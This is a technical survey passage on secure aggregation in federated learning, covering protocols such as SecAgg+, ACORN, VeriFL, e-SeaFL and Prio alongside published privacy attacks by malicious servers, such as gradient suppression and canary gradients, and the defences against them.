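*Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, which introduced SecAgg+, gives two figures that show how much more overhead is needed to protect against a malicious server. With an honest-but-curious server, the protocol can handle a billion clients with the same overhead per client as the 2017 protocol has with a thousand. In the "semi-malicious" setting with 10,000 clients, each client needs to communicate with 3 percent of the others, or about 300, to guarantee that the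 sum contains its input and at least 5,000 others, even if 5 percent of the clients are corrupt and another 5 percent drop out.

That is far fewer than the 9,999 partners each client has in the 2017 protocol, but the guarantee is weaker. With a threshold of 9,500, the 2017 protocol would tolerate the same collusion and dropouts but guarantee 9,000 honest inputs.

According to *DisAgg* (2026), the sparse graph reduces the server's total communication and checking from being proportional to $n^2$ to being proportional to $n \log n$. Clients with large updates save less data, because the update makes up most of what they send. Bell and colleagues compared the two for 1,000 clients and updates of about 262,000 entries. An unprotected update took 705 kilobytes, and one protected with SecAgg+ took 1,030. Raising both the corrupt fraction and the dropout fraction from 5 to 33 percent added only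 32 kilobytes. These figures assume an honest-but-curious server.

*ACORN*, by Bell and colleagues, also reduces the computation. In SecAgg+, a client expands every seed into a full-length mask before adding the masks. *ACORN* uses lattice encryption, which lets the client add short keys first and expand only the sum. This made clients two to eight times faster in practical settings but increased the data in the example from 1,030 to 1,111 kilobytes.

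*ACORN* also deals with malicious clients. Each client attaches a zero-knowledge proof showing that its hidden update stays within agreed limits, without revealing the update. With the proofs, Bell and colleagues report only about 10 percent more communication, but up to 80 seconds of computation on a laptop for an update with 250,000 entries. This version detects cheating but cannot identify the cheater. A stronger version removes the bad updates and continues. It needs 1,350 kilobytes of communication per client in the same example, or 14 megabytes if a third of the clients may be corrupt. Bell and colleagues proved the stronger version secure only against an honest-but-curious server. The proofs also don't stop a server from sending a doctored model to a client it is targeting.

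### A hospital protocol that still needs an honest setup

Recent work still relies on honest registration. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, Rajabi and Toorani (2026) adapted SecAgg+ for hospitals that train a model to tell normal from abnormal recordings of brain activity. They simulated 10, 40 and 70 clients with a small network of about 60,000 parameters.

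The protocol's malicious-server version prevents the server from changing the list of public keys after registration. The server combines all the keys into a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes topped by a single value called the root. A short chain of hashes then proves that a particular key is in the list with that root. Clients also sign statements that they took part and release their shares only after enough neighbours have acknowledged them.

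Rajabi and Toorani assume that key generation, registration and the submission of neighbour lists are honest during setup. A fake client that the server registers in this phase gets a valid Merkle proof like any other client. The server could also give two clients different Merkle roots, and the protocol has no step in which clients compare roots.

In the three configurations, 5, 9 and 11 neighbours hold each client's shares, and the thresholds are 3, 5 and 6. The condition $k + m < 2t$ becomes $5 + m < 6$, $9 + m < 10$ and $11 + m < 12$, so it holds only if $m$ is zero. A single colluding neighbour, or a fake one accepted at registration, could be enough for the server to recover both of a hospital's masks. This is consistent with the stated assumptions, which exclude collusion and malicious clients, but it makes an honest setup essential.

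The extra safeguards themselves were fairly cheap. Over 100 training rounds, Rajabi and Toorani measured:

| Clients | Total traffic, honest-but-curious server | Total traffic, malicious server | Computation per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 248 MB | 257 MB | 0.9 s → 1.6 s |
| 40 | 1,005 MB | 1,096 MB | 1.6 s → 2.9 s |
| 70 | 1,771 MB | 2,004 MB | 1.9 s → 3.6 s |

With 70 clients, the server spent 40 seconds on the sparse honest-but-curious protocol and 803 seconds on the 2017 one. Training with the sparse protocol took about 55 percent longer than without protection, and the malicious-server safeguards added less than 1 percent to that. The measured cryptographic work accounts for only a few minutes of the extra 2.75 hours, so most of the delay probably came from the additional messages in the simulation.

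Two further variants add a notary, a separate party that helps the clients check the server's total. Both variants roughly double the traffic, and the notary must not collude with the server.

Rajabi and Toorani did not keep the accuracy figures for unprotected training, so their results cannot show whether the protection affected the model. They also did not simulate deliberate dropouts or a server that shows clients different lists. The measurements therefore show how much overhead the safeguards add in ordinary rounds, but not whether they withstand an attack.

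## A server that sends different models to different clients

Secure aggregation protects the updates that clients submit, but the server influences those updates because it chooses the model that each client trains. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that a malicious server can use this influence to read one client's update, even if the aggregation is perfect, the public key directory is honest and no client colludes. In their attack, which they call model inconsistency, the server sends different clients different versions of the model in the same round.

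### Making every other update zero

In the simplest attack, gradient suppression, the server sends the genuine model to its target and a sabotaged one to everyone else. The sabotaged model produces a gradient of zero on any data. If client 2 is the target in the running example, clients 1 and 3 submit 0 instead of 3 and 9. Secure aggregation then correctly reveals the sum, 0 + 5 + 0 = 5, which is client 2's value.

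The sabotage exploits ReLU, which makes a neuron output $z = w \cdot x + b$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Without knowing anything about the clients' data, the server can set $w$ to 0 and $b$ to −1, so that $z$ is −1 for every input and the neuron always outputs 0. A slight change to $w$ or $b$ would not alter that output, so the gradient for both is zero.

In a simple network, the server only needs to disable the first layer this way and keep all the other biases at or below zero. Many modern networks rescale the values before each ReLU with two learned parameters, and setting both to zero has the same effect. If a network doesn't use ReLU, the server can disable the last two layers instead. Only the final layer's biases may still receive a gradient, and the server can ignore those few numbers.

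The attack also works with federated averaging. Training doesn't change a model whose gradients are always zero, so the other clients return the sabotaged parameters $\tilde{w}$ exactly as they received them. If all $n$ clients have equal weight, the sum is

$$(n-1)\,\tilde{w} + w_{\text{target}} ,$$

and the server subtracts the first term, which it knows.

Adding clients doesn't help, because their updates are all zero and the sum is still the target's update. The bound by Elkordy and colleagues, in which leakage shrinks as the group grows, relies on the other updates to obscure the target's, and zeros don't. A minimum group size doesn't prevent the attack either, since all the clients do take part. The server needs no accomplices because honest clients compute the zeros themselves. Each attack takes one round, so the server could attack $n$ clients in $n$ rounds, with honest training between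 them.

Systems where only the clients can decrypt the sum are slightly better protected. The server can still multiply the encrypted parameters by zero before sending them out, but it needs one colluding client to tell it the result.

Gradient suppression gives the server the update it would have seen without secure aggregation, but the server still has to reconstruct the data from that update. Pasquini and colleagues showed reconstructed pictures from two data sets, but did not measure how often reconstruction succeeds. Reconstruction can be nearly complete under favourable conditions, as in the attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi on honestly trained networks. A server that combined the two attacks would never have to send its target a suspicious model.

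### Testing for one property of the data

Gradient suppression is easy to notice because every client except the target computes an all-zero gradient. Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed a subtler attack, the canary gradient, which reveals a yes-or-no fact about the target's data, such as whether the target is training on a particular photo.

The server trains a detector for a particular photo into the target client's copy of the model. The detector's parameters receive a non-zero gradient only if the client's batch contains the photo. In every other client's copy, the server sets the same parameters to zero, which keeps their gradients at zero too. The rest of the model trains normally. When the server receives the summed gradients, it checks only the detector's entries. If they aren't zero, the photo was probably in the target's batch.

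Pasquini and colleagues tested this on ResNet20, a small image network. The detector used two parameters, about 0.0007 percent of the total. To build it, the server needs the target photo and a collection of other pictures to train the detector on what to ignore. The clients' pictures and the server's collection came from different data sets, in all six pairings of CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, with 50 target photos for each pairing.

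The detector never missed a photo that was in the batch. Its only errors were false alarms caused by similar pictures. Overall accuracy was about 99 percent for batches of up to 128 pictures and stayed above 96 percent in the worst configuration. In federated averaging, the target's own training gradually weakens the detector, but accuracy remained at about 97 percent or more. The server can slow this weakening by having clients take smaller training steps.

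### Altering the model for everyone

A server can also send all clients the same altered model, designed so that individual training examples can still be recovered from the sum. In 2021, Fowl and colleagues did this by adding a layer to the front of the network. All the neurons in that layer measure the same feature, such as a picture's brightness, but each has a different threshold.

Suppose three pictures have a brightness of 2, 5 and 8, and the thresholds are 1, 4 and 7. The first neuron responds to all three pictures, the second to the two brighter ones, and the third only to the brightest. The server sets up the next layer to treat all the neurons alike, so subtracting the third neuron's gradients from the second's leaves only the contribution of the picture with brightness 5. Dividing the remaining weight gradient by the remaining bias gradient recovers that picture.

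Adding clients makes this attack harder, because the server can recover a picture only if no other picture falls between the same two thresholds. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) calculates that with as many equally likely intervals as pictures, about 37 percent of the intervals contain exactly one. At that ratio, 1,000 clients with 64 pictures each would require a layer of 64,000 neurons. Since a CIFAR10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, the layer would add 197 million weights, or almost 800 megabytes, to each client's download. To place the thresholds well, the server must also know roughly how the feature is distributed in the clients' data.

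Later attacks have different requirements. *LOKI* (2023) also inserts extra layers, but it is a form of model inconsistency because each client gets its own filters. It works with federated averaging and can show whose data the server has recovered. *Scale-MIA* (2023) keeps the agreed architecture and puts the thresholds in an existing layer near the output. The server recovers the network's internal summary of each picture, then uses a decoder to turn it back into an image. To train the decoder, the server needs pictures that resemble the clients'.

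*Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) describes an attack that changes only the model's parameters and recovers the inputs exactly, whatever the batch size. When secure aggregation is used, the attack may need many rounds and doesn't necessarily show which client an input came from. It works only if clients take a single training step per round.

### Checking that everyone has the same model

The easiest defence against gradient suppression is for clients to leave the round if their gradient is entirely zero, so that too few remain for the server to unmask the sum. This doesn't stop the canary attack, which suppresses only a couple of entries. The server can also avoid exact zeros by sending the target an untrained model and everyone else a well-trained one, so that the others' gradients are small and the target's gradient dominates the sum.

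A more general defence is for clients to compare the models they received. Each client signs a hash of the model it received and sends the signed hash to the others through the server, and all clients leave if the hashes differ. With 1,000 clients, 32-byte hashes and 64-byte signatures, each client downloads about 96 kilobytes. The comparison adds a round of messages in which phones can drop out, but clients can combine it with the key exchange whenever they need new keys.

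*Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) uses several intermediate servers in place of the comparison between clients. The aggregator sends these servers an authentication code for the model, and they pass it on to the clients. A client that receives differing codes stops taking part. The check works only if at least one intermediate server gives every client the same code.

Clients can use masks to enforce consistency without extra messages. Pasquini and colleagues proposed that clients derive each pairwise mask from both the shared seed and the model they received, for instance with a hash. Two clients with different models then generate different masks, which don't cancel.

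In the earlier example of pairwise masking, client 2 shared the mask 40 with client 1 and 70 with client 3. Suppose client 2 gets the genuine model and derives these same masks, while clients 1 and 3 get the sabotaged one. From their model, they might derive 58 and 91 as their masks with client 2, and 33 as the mask they share with each other. Modulo 100, the clients send:

- Client 1: 0 + 58 + 33 = 91
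- Client 2: 5 − 40 + 70 = 35
- Client 3: 0 − 33 − 91 = −124, or 76

These add up to 202, so the server gets 2 instead of 5. It doesn't know the leftover masks, so it learns nothing about client 2's input from this result.

Comparing hashes and binding the masks to the model both stop gradient suppression, the canary attack and *LOKI*'s client-specific filters. Neither stops *Scale-MIA* or any other attack that sends everyone the same altered model, because all the hashes match. Both defences need a reliable directory, since fake clients can confirm any hash and share their masks with the server. Asynchronous training cannot use either defence, because it combines updates from different versions of the model.

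*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a method that lets the server learn an entry of the sum only if at least $t$ honest clients contributed a non-zero value to it. In gradient suppression and the canary attack, only the target contributes to the entries of interest, so the server doesn't learn them. The method also works against altered models that make the updates sparse. However, a server could probably still pass the threshold by sending the other clients models that produce tiny gradients instead of zeros.

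This protection also lets the server learn which entries of each client's update are non-zero, which alone can reveal a user's vocabulary.

### Can clients recognise an altered model?

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) argued in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* that clients have no foolproof way to tell a manipulated model from an honestly trained one. A client receives the model only occasionally and has no information about the data used to update it in between.

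Wang and Li disagreed, arguing that no attack can be both highly effective and hard to notice, and that such attacks are therefore not a serious threat in practice. Standard software rejects or ignores parameters for layers that aren't in the client's own copy of the architecture, which defeats attacks that insert layers. Parameters set by hand leave visible patterns, such as a layer in which every neuron has the same weights.

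SEER, which Garov and colleagues published in 2024, was the hardest case for them. It trains the model together with a secret decoder and can extract one picture, such as the darkest, from a batch of 512. Because the parameters come from ordinary training methods, they show no obvious pattern. But SEER depends on batch normalisation, which rescales values using averages over the whole batch and which many newer networks don't use. Several local training steps also overwrite its changes. Neither limitation applies to the canary attack, which Pasquini and colleagues tested without batch normalisation and with several local steps.

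Wang and Li also proposed a detector that trains the received model for five steps on 128 examples and looks for abnormal changes. The check takes less than a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. Their main results cover only one attack.

*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader test with four attacks, including SEER and *Scale-MIA*. One check looks for layers whose neurons are too similar. The others compare the client's errors and gradients under the new model with those under the model it last trained, because an altered model is suddenly much worse at its task.

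The checks flagged every manipulated round in all 22 combinations of attack, data set and group size, with ten runs of each. In 19 of the combinations, they wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of honest rounds. In the worst, they wrongly flagged 34 percent, so a client would have needlessly skipped a third of the training. With less sensitive thresholds, that figure fell to 4 percent and the checks still caught nearly all the attacks. The checks also worked well against SEER and one other attack when only 30 percent of clients took part in each round, so comparing the new model with an outdated one was not a serious problem.

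This is good evidence that the checks work against the four attacks as published, but none of those attacks was designed to evade them. Attackers have adapted before. *The Gradient Puppeteer* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that gets past an earlier client-side test. Carletti and colleagues also did not test gradient suppression or the canary attack. In gradient suppression, the target receives the genuine model, so it can't detect the attack by inspecting that model and depends on the other clients to notice that theirs are broken and leave.

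All these attacks require a server that departs from the protocol, so an intruder who can only copy data cannot carry them out. A few dishonest employees could be enough, however. Boenisch and colleagues pointed out that two or three employees can often approve a change to a company's code, and those employees could attack in only a few rounds. Checks on the client would make this risky, provided that the same people don't also control the client software. On phones, the company that runs the server usually writes that software too, and it could leave the checks out.

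### Noise that depends on the other clients

Clients can use differential privacy without recognising an attack. Each client limits the length of its update and adds noise to it, whatever model it received. Clients must add the noise themselves because a malicious server could skip that step.

In distributed differential privacy, each client adds only a share of the noise. Boenisch and colleagues describe a version in which each of $M$ clients limits its update to length $c$ and adds random noise with variance

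$$\frac{\sigma^2 c^2}{M-1}$$

to every entry, where $\sigma$ sets the overall noise level. Variances add up, so any $M-1$ clients together supply the full $\sigma^2 c^2$. If only $h$ clients add their share, the standard deviation of the noise in the sum is

$$\sigma c \sqrt{\frac{h}{M-1}} .$$

With 101 clients and $\sigma c = 10$, each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the total depends on how many of them do so:

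| Clients that add noise | Standard deviation of the noise in the sum |
|---|---|
| 101 | 10.0 |
| 51 | 7.1 |
| 26 | 5.1 |
| 11 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 |

If the other 100 clients are fake and add no noise, the target's data is protected by a tenth of the intended noise. A guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ then weakens to an $\varepsilon$ of more than 10. In the worst case, the target's data could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of more than 20,000 instead of 2.7.

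Gradient suppression alone doesn't have this effect, because honest clients add noise even to an update of zero. With 101 honest clients, the server would get the target's update with the full noise of 10. Boenisch and colleagues concluded that distributed differential privacy can still protect the target. Pasquini and colleagues were less reassured, because the server can attribute anything it can make out through the noise to the target. Colluding clients could also leave out their share of the noise.

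Boenisch and colleagues instead combined fake clients with an altered model. They simulated rounds of 50 clients with 20 CIFAR10 pictures each, replaced some of the clients with fake ones, and counted how many of the target's pictures the server could separate from all the others:

| Honest clients, including the target | Target's pictures the server could isolate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 5 | 63% |
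| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 30 | 13% |
| 40 | 0% |

The isolated pictures were still noisy, but with batches of 100, the altered model made the same picture appear in the gradients of up to 70 neurons. Averaging 70 noisy copies reduces the noise by a factor of about eight, which made some of the pictures recognisable in a test with a low noise level.

The attack requires the server to fill a round with its own devices, which takes substantial resources but is feasible. Google researchers once added 189 devices of their own to Gboard's training for an experiment. Making every client prove that it added noise would not help, because the server knows what noise its fake clients added and can subtract it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) suggests that secure hardware on the clients could attest that they added the noise correctly and secretly.

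Google's system for text selection on Android has the same weakness. In *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning*, Hartmann and Kairouz (2023) state that its privacy guarantee holds against an honest-but-curious server. They acknowledge that a malicious server might get around it by using fake clients that add no noise or by manipulating the key exchange. Even without such an attack, $\varepsilon$ is in the hundreds, though the noise still more than halved the models' tendency to memorise training data in Google's tests.

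With local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to protect itself even if everyone else colludes with the server. This limits the leakage from gradient suppression, the canary attack, altered models and fake clients, although a weak privacy setting or many rounds can still reveal a lot. *Cutting Through Privacy* calls it the only robust defence its authors know of against their attack.

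The disadvantage is that the model updates become noisier. If each of the 101 clients adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the standard deviation of the noise in the sum rises from 10 to about 100. To make the average update as precise as with distributed noise, the server would need about 10,000 clients in each round instead of 101.

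## A server that reports the wrong sum

Secure aggregation limits what the server learns, but in most versions the clients have to trust the total it reports. If the server leaves out client 2 and announces a total of 12 instead of 17, client 1 subtracts its own 3 and concludes that the others hold 9 between them. Client 2 concludes that the others hold 7, and client 3 that they hold 3. Each result is plausible, as it would be for almost any other total, because no client knows what the others submitted.

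The server can report a wrong sum without reading any of the updates. It can pretend that some clients dropped out, or ignore the updates and return a model of its own. If it adds ciphertexts, it can also count client 3 twice and return 26. According to *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning from Partial Decryption Verifiable Threshold Multi-Client Functional Encryption*, an aggregator may want to poison the model, or it may return random values to avoid computing the sum. Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*, add that it could tamper with the weights to make later attacks on privacy easier.

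### Adding up hashes along with the inputs

Verifiable aggregation gives clients a second quantity that has to match the total. The simplest is a homomorphic hash, a short fingerprint of an input. Combining the fingerprints of several inputs gives the fingerprint of their sum. In the toy system with $g = 2$ and arithmetic modulo 47, the hash of $x$ is $2^x$. The clients sign their hashes and send them to one another through the server:

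- Client 1: $2^3 = 8$
- Client 2: $2^5 = 32$
- Client 3: $2^9 = 512$, or 42

The product of the three is 36 modulo 47. If the server reports 17, each client computes $2^{17}$ and also gets 36. If the server reports 12, the clients get 7 and reject the total.

For an update with $d$ entries, the hash uses a different base for each entry:

$$h(x) = g_1^{x_1}\, g_2^{x_2} \cdots g_d^{x_d} .$$

The hash is equally short whether an update has ten entries or ten million. Finding two updates with the same hash is as hard as computing discrete logarithms, provided that nobody knows how the bases are related. Someone who knew that $g_2 = g_1^5$ could raise the first entry by 5 and lower the second by 1 without changing the hash. Clients therefore have to trust whoever picks the bases, unless they derive the bases from a public hash function.

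### How VeriFL's hashes exposed inputs

VeriFL, a system from 2021, checked totals with hashes of this kind. Guo (2022), who co-wrote VeriFL, reported a flaw in *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in “VeriFL”*. The same input always has the same hash, so anyone who sees client 2's hash, 32, can try $2^0$, $2^1$ and so on until $2^5$ matches. Nobody could guess a million unpredictable entries this way, but some updates have only a few likely values. An attacker who suspects what data a client holds can also compute the update those data would produce and compare its hash with the client's.

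In Guo's repaired version, clients hash their masked inputs. In the earlier example with private masks, they would hash 79, 71 and 66 instead of 3, 5 and 9. The protocol then depends on the order of the steps:

1. Each client commits to the seeds of its masks, which fixes them without revealing them.
2. It sends its masked input and a signed hash of it.
3. The server publishes the masked total, 216, and passes on the signed hashes.
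4. Only then do the clients reveal what they need to remove the private masks. These add up to 99, which leaves 117, or 17.
5. In a later verification step, the clients check the masked total against the hashes.

The commitments force colluding clients to fix the sum of their inputs before they learn the total. Guo proved the protocol secure against a malicious server if the number of colluding clients is below both $t$ and $2t - n$. For ten clients ($n = 10$) and a threshold of seven ($t = 7$), that allows three colluders, as in the protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues. Clients need a public key directory, but nobody has to hand out secret verification keys.

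The masked input and the masked total are the only messages that grow with the length of the update. One check can cover a batch of rounds, but clients may then train on a false total before they discover the error.

### One verification secret for all clients

According to its abstract, *VerifyNet* (2020) was the first federated learning framework to combine privacy with verification. The server must return a proof with each total, and the proof depends on keys that the clients share.

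In a simplified scheme, all clients know the secret number 7 and multiply their inputs, 3, 5 and 9, by it to get the tags 21, 35 and 63. The inputs add up to 17 and the tags to 119, which is 7 × 17. Here the server could find the secret by dividing 119 by 17, but real schemes prevent this by putting the tags in exponents. A server that doesn't know the secret then cannot work out the right tag for a wrong sum such as 12. But if client 1 reveals the 7, the server can report 12 with the tag 84, and everyone will accept it.

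*Enhanced Security Verifiable Secure Aggregation Scheme in Federated Learning* reports that VerifyNet has this weakness and confirms it by experiment. It also describes a replay attack that uses differences between past results. For example, if two earlier totals were 17 and 14, with tags of 119 and 98, the server can add 3 to a later total and 21 to its tag without knowing the secret. With 500 clients and 5,000 gradients each, the paper's proposed fix adds about 0.6 percent to the computation and 3.5 percent to the communication.

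Many other schemes fail when the server colludes with a client. *Privacy-Preserving Data Aggregation with Public Verifiability Against Internal Adversaries* (Palazzo, Dekker and colleagues, 2024) found only three earlier designs that considered a malicious aggregator colluding with malicious users. In one, a client could apparently help the aggregator create valid signatures for any total. Another let an attacker guess small inputs by brute force.

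### Assisting nodes and a proof of honest aggregation

*Efficient Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Machine Learning* (Behnia, Chow and colleagues, 2023) presents e-SeaFL, which also uses a shared verification secret. Each client agrees on a permanent seed with each of a few assisting nodes. In each round, the client derives one mask per node, adds all the masks to its update and sends the result to the server. It tells the nodes only that it is taking part.

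With two nodes, client 1 might add the masks 20 and 35, client 2 the masks 60 and 12, and client 3 the masks 44 and 81. The server receives 58, 77 and 34, modulo 100. The first node adds up its three masks and sends 24, and the second sends 28. The server then computes 169 − 24 − 28 = 117, which is 17 modulo 100. If client 2 drops out, the nodes leave its masks out of their sums. The updates stay private as long as at least one node is honest.

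This part is fast. With 1,000 clients, three nodes and updates of 16,000 entries, each client needed 4.8 milliseconds per round and each node about 0.7 seconds. Each client uploaded 63 kilobytes, which is slightly more than the update itself and about half as much as in Flamingo.

The proof of honest aggregation is much slower. One node picks a secret $\rho$ during setup and sends it to all the clients. Each client then commits to its update $w$ with

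$$h^{r} \cdot g_1^{\rho w_1} \cdots g_d^{\rho w_d} ,$$

where $h$ is another public base and $r$ is a number that hides the update. The server multiplies the commitments, removes the $h$ factors with the nodes' help, and sends the result to the clients, who compare it with the total. Computing the commitment took a client 2.6 minutes on a laptop. Behnia and colleagues attribute most of this to unoptimised code. A commitment adds only 64 bytes to the upload, and combining 1,000 of them took the server 21 milliseconds.

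The proof assumes that the server doesn't collude with any client, because a single client could reveal $\rho$. Collusion would threaten privacy too. The number $r$ also masks the update's first entry, so a server that guesses an update can work out the matching $r$ and, if it knows $\rho$, check whether the guess fits the commitment.

Even without collusion, the published check accepts some false totals. The server supplies both the total and the proof, and the check doesn't include the round number, so the server can resend the pair from an earlier round. It can also double every entry in the total and square the proof, which in the simplified scheme is like reporting 34 with the tag 238 (7 × 34). Or it can reverse the sign of every entry and invert the proof, which would push the model away from what the clients had learned. The paper's definition of forgery does not count such multiples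 as forgeries. A new secret for each round would prevent the replay but not the scaling.

### A separate key for each client

Bottoni and colleagues avoid a shared secret by using multi-key homomorphic authenticators. These are signatures that the server can add up even though each client has its own signing key.

A trusted entity first generates public parameters and goes offline. Each client then creates a secret signing key and a public verification key, and posts the public one on a bulletin board under its identity. A training round has four steps:

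1. Each client trains the model and divides its update into columns, for example ten columns of 100,000 entries.
2. It masks the update with a version of the protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues. It also signs each column before masking, and sends the masked update and the authenticators to the server.
3. The server adds the masked updates to get the total, combines the authenticators for each column, and returns both.
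4. Each client checks the total against the combined authenticators and the verification keys of all participants. If a check fails, it discards the round.

If the server changes 17 to 12, it needs an authenticator for 12 under all three clients' keys, and it cannot produce one on its own. The published steps don't mention a round number, so an implementation would need to add one to stop the server from returning an old total with its old authenticator.

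For a million parameters, signing took a client 2.8 seconds and checking took 10 milliseconds. The paper doesn't explain the difference, although both steps process every entry. The server needed 15 milliseconds to combine the authenticators of 1,000 clients. Each authenticator is 0.28 kilobytes, so ten columns add under 3 kilobytes to the upload. The times exclude masking. They come from a machine with 32 virtual processors, so a phone would probably take much longer to sign.

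The signatures work on whole numbers, so the values they sign must be rounded. Rounding to two decimal places cut accuracy on CIFAR images from 79 to 10 percent. Rounding to four caused no measurable loss on any of the three data sets.

Separate keys don't solve the collusion problem. If client 1 gives the server its signing key, the server can learn the true total, 17, and then sign −2 in place of client 1's 3. The inputs −2, 5 and 9 add up to 12, and the check succeeds. A malicious client can always distort the sum through its own input, but here the server can choose the distortion after seeing the total. It can then replace the whole model with one it prepared in advance, an attack that Guo's commitments prevent.

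The authenticators can also leak information. "Context-hiding" means that a combined authenticator does not reveal the inputs behind it, but the server also receives each client's own authenticator. Since the verification keys are public, the server can check a guess about one client's column, just as an attacker could with VeriFL's original hashes. A full column of 100,000 entries is hard to guess, but guessing would be easier if columns were split further, as Bottoni and colleagues suggest for speed, or if the server sent a doctored model that made most of the entries zero.

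A malicious client can also make an honest server look dishonest. If client 2 submits 5 but signs 6, the total is 17 while the authenticators correspond to 18, so everyone rejects the round. The server cannot identify the client responsible because it sees only the masked 5. In Guo's version, the server can check each hash because it holds the masked input that the client hashed.

The described protocol needs every client to respond, and the paper leaves dropouts to a future extension.

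### Splitting the verification secret

The scheme by Palazzo and colleagues, called mPVAS, resists collusion by dividing the verification secret $s$ among the clients. If the scheme has to withstand $k$ malicious clients, it takes $k + 1$ shares to use $s$. Each client therefore needs $k$ others to help sign its input. The finished signature has the form

$$(\text{mask}) \cdot \left(H(t)^{s_i}\, g^{x_i}\right)^{s} ,$$

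where $s_i$ is the client's own key, and the masks cancel only when the server combines all the signatures. An attacker cannot use one client's signature to test guesses, and the round number $t$ prevents replays.

This protection requires a lot of interaction. To withstand 50 colluders among 100 clients, each client needs help from 50 others to produce its signature in every round. Palazzo and colleagues designed the scheme for single numbers, such as meter readings, and the basic version assumes that nobody drops out. The scheme also needs a dealer to choose $s$ and distribute the shares, and a dealer that kept $s$ could help the server forge totals. Palazzo and colleagues note that nearly all related schemes need a trusted dealer too.

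*Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) divides the work between an aggregation server and a verification server. Either server alone can forge a total only by guessing, with at most about a one in four billion chance of success if the scheme's two number ranges each have 32 bits. The scheme assumes that the two servers do not collude.

### What a correct total leaves open

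A valid proof shows only that the total matches the inputs. In gradient suppression, clients 1 and 3 really submit zero, so the total of 5 is correct and passes every check.

Clients may also submit dishonest inputs. Guo points out that a malicious client can exploit the modulus. If client 1 submits 95 instead of 3, the inputs add up to 109, which wraps to 9 modulo 100, and the proof is valid. Preventing this requires separate checks on each client's input.

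The same problem arises when local servers add up the updates of nearby devices and pass on the results. In *TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026), the local servers check one another for inconsistent messages. If a local server makes up a value and reports it consistently, the protocol cannot detect that the value is false, though it can limit the damage.

A proof also doesn't show that the server invited the right clients. If a scheme tolerates dropouts, the server can report that client 2 dropped out and return 12 with a valid proof for clients 1 and 3. Client 2 can object if it sees the list of participants, but the others cannot tell whether it dropped out. Fake clients with registered keys also produce valid proofs.

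Finally, the server may return a correct total and then build the next model from something else. Five hospitals that take part in every round can prevent this by computing each new model themselves. To do the same, a phone that takes part only in rounds 3 and 80 would have to download and check the totals of the 76 rounds in between, which is about 3 gigabytes at 40 megabytes per total.

This check also conflicts with differential privacy if the server adds the noise. Clients can verify the exact sum only if they receive it, but the noise is supposed to hide that sum from anyone who sees the model. If clients add the noise before aggregation, they can verify the noisy total instead.

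## Two servers that must not collude

If two organisations each run a server, a client can hide its update by splitting it between them, without masks or long-term keys. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a system that collects statistics this way, and later two-server systems reuse much of its design.

### Splitting, adding and combining

Prio uses the simplest kind of secret sharing, in which the shares add up to the input. Modulo 100, the client with 5 might send 63 to server A and 42 to server B:

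| Client | Input | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 31 | 72 |
| 2 | 5 | 63 | 42 |
| 3 | 9 | 71 | 38 |
| Total, modulo 100 | 17 | 65 | 52 |

Each server publishes only the total of its own column, and the two totals add up to 17 modulo 100.

Each client sends its shares once and can then go offline. If a client drops out before sending them, both servers leave it out and can still sum the other clients' updates. To avoid doubling the upload, the client can send server B a short random seed, from which B generates its share, and send server A the difference between the update and that share. A 40-megabyte update then requires uploading 40 megabytes plus a few dozen bytes.

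### Checking an input without seeing it

In this basic scheme, a malicious client can submit any number. Prio therefore requires a proof that the input is in the allowed range, and the client splits the proof between the servers too.

Suppose inputs must lie between 0 and 15. The client whose input is 5 also sends shares of its four binary digits, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The servers first check that the digits represent the input: 0 × 8 + 1 × 4 + 0 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This takes only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, so each server can work on its own shares. The two results must agree when combined.

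They also have to check that each digit $d$ is 0 or 1, which means that $d(d-1) = 0$. The servers can't multiply two hidden numbers by working on their shares separately, so the client does the multiplication and they test its answer. In a slightly simplified version for the digit 1, the client has to show that 1 × 0 = 0. It picks a random line that equals 1 at $t = 1$ and another that equals 0 there, and multiplies them:

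$$f(t) = 7 - 6t, \qquad g(t) = 4 - 4t, \qquad h(t) = f(t)\,g(t) = 28 - 52t + 24t^2 .$$

The client sends shares of the random starting values, 7 and 4, and of the coefficients of $h$. With these and their shares of the digit, the servers can compute shares of all three polynomials at any point. They check that $h(1) = 0$, then pick a random point, say 3, and combine their shares there. They get $f(3) = -11$, $g(3) = -8$ and $h(3) = 88$, which is the product of $f(3)$ and $g(3)$, as it should be. The random starting values keep these numbers from revealing the digit.

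A cheating client might submit 2 as a digit. The true product at $t = 1$ is 2 × 1 = 2, so the client has to send a false $h$ that equals 0 there. With $f(t) = 7 - 5t$ and $g(t) = 4 - 3t$, it might send $28 - 43t + 15t^2$. At $t = 3$ the product is 40 but $h$ gives 34, so the servers reject the input. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at at most two points, so a client that doesn't know the test point in advance has almost no chance of passing if the servers calculate modulo a large prime $p$. A single test can cover $M$ multiplications, and a false proof passes with probability at most $(2M+1)/p$.

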